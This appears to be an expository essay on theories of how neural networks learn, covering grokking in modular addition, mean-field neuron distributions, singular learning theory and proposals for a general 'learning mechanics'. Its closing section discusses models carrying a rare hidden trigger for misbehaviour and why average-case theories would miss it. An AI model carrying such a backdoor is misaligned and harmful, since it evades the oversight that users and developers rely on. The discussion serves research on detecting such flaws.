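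The reward for a weak wave is almost zero, so $r=0$ is always a minimum of the energy. As the noise $T$ falls, $U$ grows and another minimum forms at a large value of $r$. When $U=2\sqrt{\gamma/3}$, this minimum lies at $r=\sqrt{3/\gamma}$ and is as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons then develop a strong wave, while intermediate strengths remain very unlikely. This is a first-order phase transition, like the condensation of water vapour, whereas the magnet's average direction in the earlier section grows continuously from zero.

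The neurons that acquire a wave reduce the remaining error, which lowers $U$ so that the other neurons are no longer driven to acquire one. Over a range of noise levels, neurons with and without the wave therefore coexist, like droplets in vapour. In Rubin and colleagues' numerical solution for $p=401$ and 1,000 neurons, this mixed phase begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. As the noise variance falls through this range, the share of the target missing from the mean output drops from almost 100 per cent to about 70 per cent. The error declines gradually even though the weights of individual neurons jump. The mean output is $m$ times the target, so its largest entry is already the right answer when $m$ is only 0.3.

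The change in the kernel explains why the transition should help on new pairs. Before the transition, the similarity of two pairs depends only on how many of their numbers match. Renaming the numbers would not change this kernel, so it does not encode that 5 follows 4. For $p=113$, there are 12,544 equally difficult directions. By the dimension count used for sparse parity, training on 30 per cent of the table captures at most 31 per cent of the target on average, little more than the share already seen.

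After the transition, the kernel has larger eigenvalues for combinations in which both numbers have the same frequency, because a wave that is strong in one half of a neuron's weights is also strong in the other. If one neuron in twenty contains a given frequency, these eigenvalues are about twenty times those for combinations of different frequencies. A predictor with this kernel can use the training examples to fill in the rest of the table.

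### How close the derivation comes to the real circuit

The theory and the original experiment differ in several ways:

| | Nanda and colleagues | Rubin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer with ReLU neurons | Two-layer network with squared activations |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, which penalises low probability for the right answer | Squared error |
| Training | AdamW, a variant of gradient descent, with weight decay | Noisy training to equilibrium, with an added penalty |
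| Training data | 30 per cent of the pairs | All pairs |
| Transition occurs as | Training continues | Noise falls |

The most important difference is that the training set contains every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs to test, so the calculation cannot show delayed improvement on them. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation removes this effect. They compared their predictions with Andrey Gromov's earlier experiments, where the weights had the predicted cosine form, and trained no networks on modular addition themselves.

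Rubin and colleagues' own experiments used a target with a linear and a cubic part, both along one input direction. They trained 200 networks, initially with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. Below a noise variance of about 0.18, some neurons aligned strongly with the target direction and the networks began to learn the cubic part, which a fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn. As the networks were scaled up, the measured distribution of neurons approached the predicted one, even for rare neurons. With only 600 examples, networks with 700 neurons also showed a late, sharp drop in test loss. These results support the proposed mechanism for grokking, but on a different task.

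The derived circuit also differs in its frequencies. Multiplying both input numbers by the same constant turns one frequency into another, so the theory treats all nonzero frequencies alike. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier results in which simple feedforward networks used all frequencies, while transformers used far fewer. The theory fits the feedforward networks better. Because it averages over training runs, it cannot explain why one particular transformer used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

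The theory also does not fully explain why most neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network use a single frequency. The added penalty treats each frequency separately, so one neuron can contain several. Taken literally, the equations imply that at very low noise every neuron contains every frequency, which would remove the kernel's preference for matching frequencies. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results with a more natural penalty on individual weights, although that calculation needs a further approximation.

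The derivation also depends on knowing the task's symmetry, which is the reason for describing the weights by waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the circuit for modular multiplication looked complicated only because researchers had analysed it with the waves suited to addition. When $p$ is prime, every nonzero remainder modulo $p$ is the remainder of a power of one suitable number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. With $p=7$, for example, $3^2$ leaves remainder 2 and $3^3$ leaves remainder 6, so $2\times 6$ leaves the same remainder as $3^5$, which is 5. The circuit again has only a few frequencies when it is described by waves over the exponents. For photographs or text, nobody knows of a comparable symmetry that would suggest the right variables in advance.

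Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) reviews proposals including first-order transitions, continuous transitions and slow, glass-like relaxation, and warns that a sudden improvement is not enough to decide between them. The gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues saw is compatible with Rubin and colleagues' jump, since the growth occurs within a single network over time, while the jump appears when comparing networks at equilibrium under different noise levels.

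### Training neurons one at a time

In *Mean field sequence* (2026), Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan tested the neuron distribution more directly by removing all interaction between neurons except through the network's output. Their wide two-layer network learned a simple function of two inputs from unlimited data. Each hidden neuron had two input weights, so it could be plotted as a point in a plane. After training, the points formed a cloverleaf.

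Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze the finished network's output and trained 2,048 new neurons independently of one another. Each started from its own random weights and learned the task in combination with the frozen output. Together, the new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss to the original's. When the frozen output came from a network closer to the fixed-kernel regime, the new neurons did not reproduce that network's distribution.

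The experiment checks the self-consistency condition that the mean-field equations rely on. Once the total output is known, each neuron's distribution follows from it, with no other coordination between neurons. But the frozen output came from a network that had already learned the task, so the experiment does not show how the neurons came to produce it together. The published comparison is also mainly visual.

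A harder test would use the sparse-parity network with nine specialised neurons. Each of those neurons provides a substantial part of the output, so the output without it differs noticeably from the frozen output. Deeper networks add a complication, because the neurons of one layer also depend on how the next layer uses their activations. Vaintrob and Greenspan call two-layer networks a special case with simpler mathematics.

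They also describe the theory of modular addition as a complete explanation that experiments have confirmed to extremely high precision. That claim goes beyond Rubin and colleagues' evidence, because their precise comparisons with trained networks were for the cubic target, not modular addition.

### Measuring the volume of good solutions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes a network by the volume of weight settings that are nearly as good as the trained ones. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the local minimum. For small $\epsilon$ and up to logarithmic factors,

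$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically along each of $D$ weight directions, $\lambda=D/2$. Flatter directions contribute less. For a single weight $w$, a loss of $w^2$ gives $\lambda=1/2$, while $w^4$ gives $1/4$.

The posterior favours solutions with a small $\lambda$ because more weight settings produce them. When the number of examples $P$ is large, it concentrates on the solution with the smallest $P\ell+\lambda\log P$, where $\ell$ is the loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda=10$ and a better one has $\lambda=50$ but a loss lower by 0.01. The simple solution dominates until there are about 43,000 examples, after which the better one does. Also for large $P$, if the network can represent the target and the loss is a negative log probability, the expected excess test loss of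 the prediction averaged over the posterior is $\lambda/P$.

Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by adding noise to a trained network's weights while keeping them near the minimum, then dividing the average increase in loss by the temperature. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery found that this estimate tracks the description length of the algorithm a network learns for modular addition, whether the network memorises or generalises. Timaeus, a research organisation, uses related measurements to study how changes in the training data affect a model.

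In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts these measurements but doubts that singular learning theory explains them. The theory's theorems keep the number of weights fixed while the number of examples goes to infinity, and a large network could need exponentially many examples for them to apply. The theorems also require the flat directions to be exactly flat. If the loss is $w^4+0.0001\,w^2$, the limiting coefficient is $1/2$ because the quadratic term dominates at the smallest scales. But at any loss well above $10^{-8}$, the volume behaves as if the coefficient were $1/4$.

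Modular addition is one of his two main examples. In the mean-field theory, each neuron's weights are a random draw from a distribution, so the leading part of the free energy is a fixed amount per neuron, given by an integral over that distribution. Singular learning theory instead predicts a rational coefficient from the geometry around a single solution. His other example is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. In real networks, the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, decline gradually, with no clear gap between large and negligible values. He finds that the predicted dependence on the number of examples is wrong.

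A defender can reply that the estimated coefficient is useful at any scale where it is measured. In the example with $w^4$, an estimate of $1/4$ correctly describes the loss at realistic noise levels, even though the theorem's limit is $1/2$. Contributions from many neurons can also add up to one large coefficient. Vaintrob largely agrees about the measurements, but would call them thermodynamic quantities rather than evidence for the theorems. His case from modular addition is weaker than he suggests, because it relies on experimental confirmation that Rubin and colleagues obtained for another task. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when the limiting formulas apply, which could be tested by measuring how the estimate changes with temperature and width.

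### From solved examples to a general theory

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that many such results are beginning to form a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would let researchers calculate averages of the training process, the hidden representations and the performance from the architecture, the data and the training rule. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. The theory would explain how circuits form and when common assumptions about them hold, such as that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space.

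Some critics object that decades of work have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large trained networks are a recent object of study and that other sciences also took decades. They admit that a theory of language models is far off, but say that partial theories already have uses beyond choosing learning rates, such as tracing predictions back to training data. Some critics say that the structure of data matters more than the network, and Simon and colleagues agree that both need a theory. Others say that the behaviour of whole models is what matters, to which Simon and colleagues answer that behaviour needs study at several levels. To those who expect AI systems to understand themselves before we do, they answer that human oversight will require a theory people can follow.

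The partial theories are the strongest part of this case because people can already use them. The larger claim is still a forecast. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of a feature and a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning among the open problems. A theory of circuits would probably need both.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, from February 2026, Greenspan, Vaintrob and their co-authors instead propose using renormalisation to describe a network at several levels of detail. For example, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, may find one feature for scientists. With more features available, it may split this into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The proposed tools would find the levels of detail that the network itself uses and establish when finer details can be ignored.

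The paper sets out a research agenda and does not claim that neural networks meet the strict conditions for renormalisation in physics. In particular, it leaves open which notion of scale to use. Noise level is a natural scale for image generators that work by removing noise, but language models have several candidates, including text length and the size of kernel eigenvalues.

Greenspan and Vaintrob work at Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS). Greenspan describes three teams in its research division, which work on learning theory, interpretability tools and artificial datasets whose structure is known in advance. Such datasets would allow a fair test of whether a tool finds that structure. *Generalization and infinite width* explains a finished piece of mathematical work behind the programme, a paper by Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni on which functions infinitely wide Bayesian networks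 can learn from a reasonable number of examples.

### Transformers and rare behaviour

The best-tested prediction for transformers concerns training settings. Simon and colleagues reproduce results for transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. The learning rate transferred across widths under maximal-update scaling but not under standard scaling, as in the deep linear networks described earlier. They caution that the infinite-width argument does not fully explain this success, because the width of practical networks is much smaller than the size of their datasets. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) applies Rubin and colleagues' picture to language by analogy. It does not derive the transition for a transformer, and neither it nor the learning-rate result identifies a circuit in a language model.

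Guarantees about rare behaviour are harder still. Suppose one input in a million contains a hidden trigger for misbehaviour. Even if the model fails on every such input, its error rate rises by at most 0.0001 percentage points. A theory's prediction of the error rate to within 0.1 percentage points would be too imprecise to reveal the problem.

Simon and colleagues say they prefer accurate average-case predictions to worst-case bounds, and they expect their theory to fail in some small or handcrafted cases. A planted trigger could be one of them. Rubin and colleagues predicted how often rare neurons occur, but rare neurons are different from rare inputs, and the network's output on common inputs may depend on a rare neuron.

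Averaged theories can still help when the dangerous input is known. The kernel formula gives the mean prediction for any input, and the posterior gives the spread across trained networks. One could use these to estimate how often training produces a network that responds to a given trigger, provided the theory remains accurate for very unlikely outputs. Finding unknown triggers would require a bound that covers all inputs, including those unlike the training data. The scale-aware agenda aims for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" about when small details can be ignored, but a trigger may depend on a detail that hardly affects typical inputs.
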